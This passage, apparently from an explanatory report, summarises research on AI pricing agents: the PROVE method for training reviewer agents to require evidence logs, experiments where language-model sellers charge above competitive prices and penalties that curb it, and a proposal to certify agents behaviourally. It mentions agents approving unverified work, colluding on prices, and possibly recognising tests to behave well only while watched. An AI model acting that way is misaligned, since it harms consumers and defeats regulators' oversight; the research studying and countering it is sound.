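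A penalty for accepting bad work is a fragile solution. Luo and colleagues calculate that if training gives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the extra penalty would have to exceed about 11 when 87 percent of the work is correct, and 36 when 95 percent is. PROVE instead rewards agents according to the evidence they had. Without the log, an agent loses a point for accepting work and loses nothing for rejecting it. With the log, it gains a point for a correct verdict and loses a point for a wrong one. Agents are also rewarded for doing their own tasks correctly, so that their work doesn't get worse as they learn to review.

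The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They then tested it on ten new sequences of tasks.

| Result over ten episodes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Acceptance after the complete log arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

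The trained model kept its full memory and did not simply learn to reject everything. When paired with an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained model in the same position.

Training the hotels' agents this way would be hard because PROVE needs a rule that a computer can check, such as whether a complete log arrived, and no document proves that a hotel set its price independently. The method would suit an agent that reviews the hotels' compliance records, since a rule could require it to see the full data log before approving a report. Luo and colleagues tested only one environment, and only with pairs of agents.

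### Penalties and certificates

Garra tested three other measures in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47. The agents used DeepSeek-V3.1, and each measure had seven runs. These results are for the prompt that told agents to avoid undermining profitability.

| Measure | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| A warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 0.24 |
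| Expected damages deducted from profits | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The damages grew with the amount a seller had overcharged and with the estimated chance of detection. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily add a seller to a market. The third seller also lowered the competitive price to 1.38, which the index takes into account.

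Fines work less well when another language model sets them. In a similar market, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found that a "warden" agent's fines lowered the average price only from 1.67 to 1.64. The paper also tested steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering worked better, lowering the average price to 1.49, close to the competitive level.

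The paper argues that AI reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. The test should judge agents by their actual prices and profits against varied opponents, including copies of themselves. Developers should not be able to find the test online and train for it. To pass, an agent would have to earn low profits and also price sensibly near the competitive level.

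A certificate would apply only to a fixed prompt template and would become void if anyone changed the prompt, fine-tuned the model or steered it. For the hotels, a narrow certificate might cover one model version, one prompt and one town. A broader one would cost less per hotel but would rely more on the agents behaving the same way elsewhere.

Agents might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. The paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity. The authority could also compare the certified agents' test prices with the prices they later charge real guests, after allowing for differences in demand and costs.
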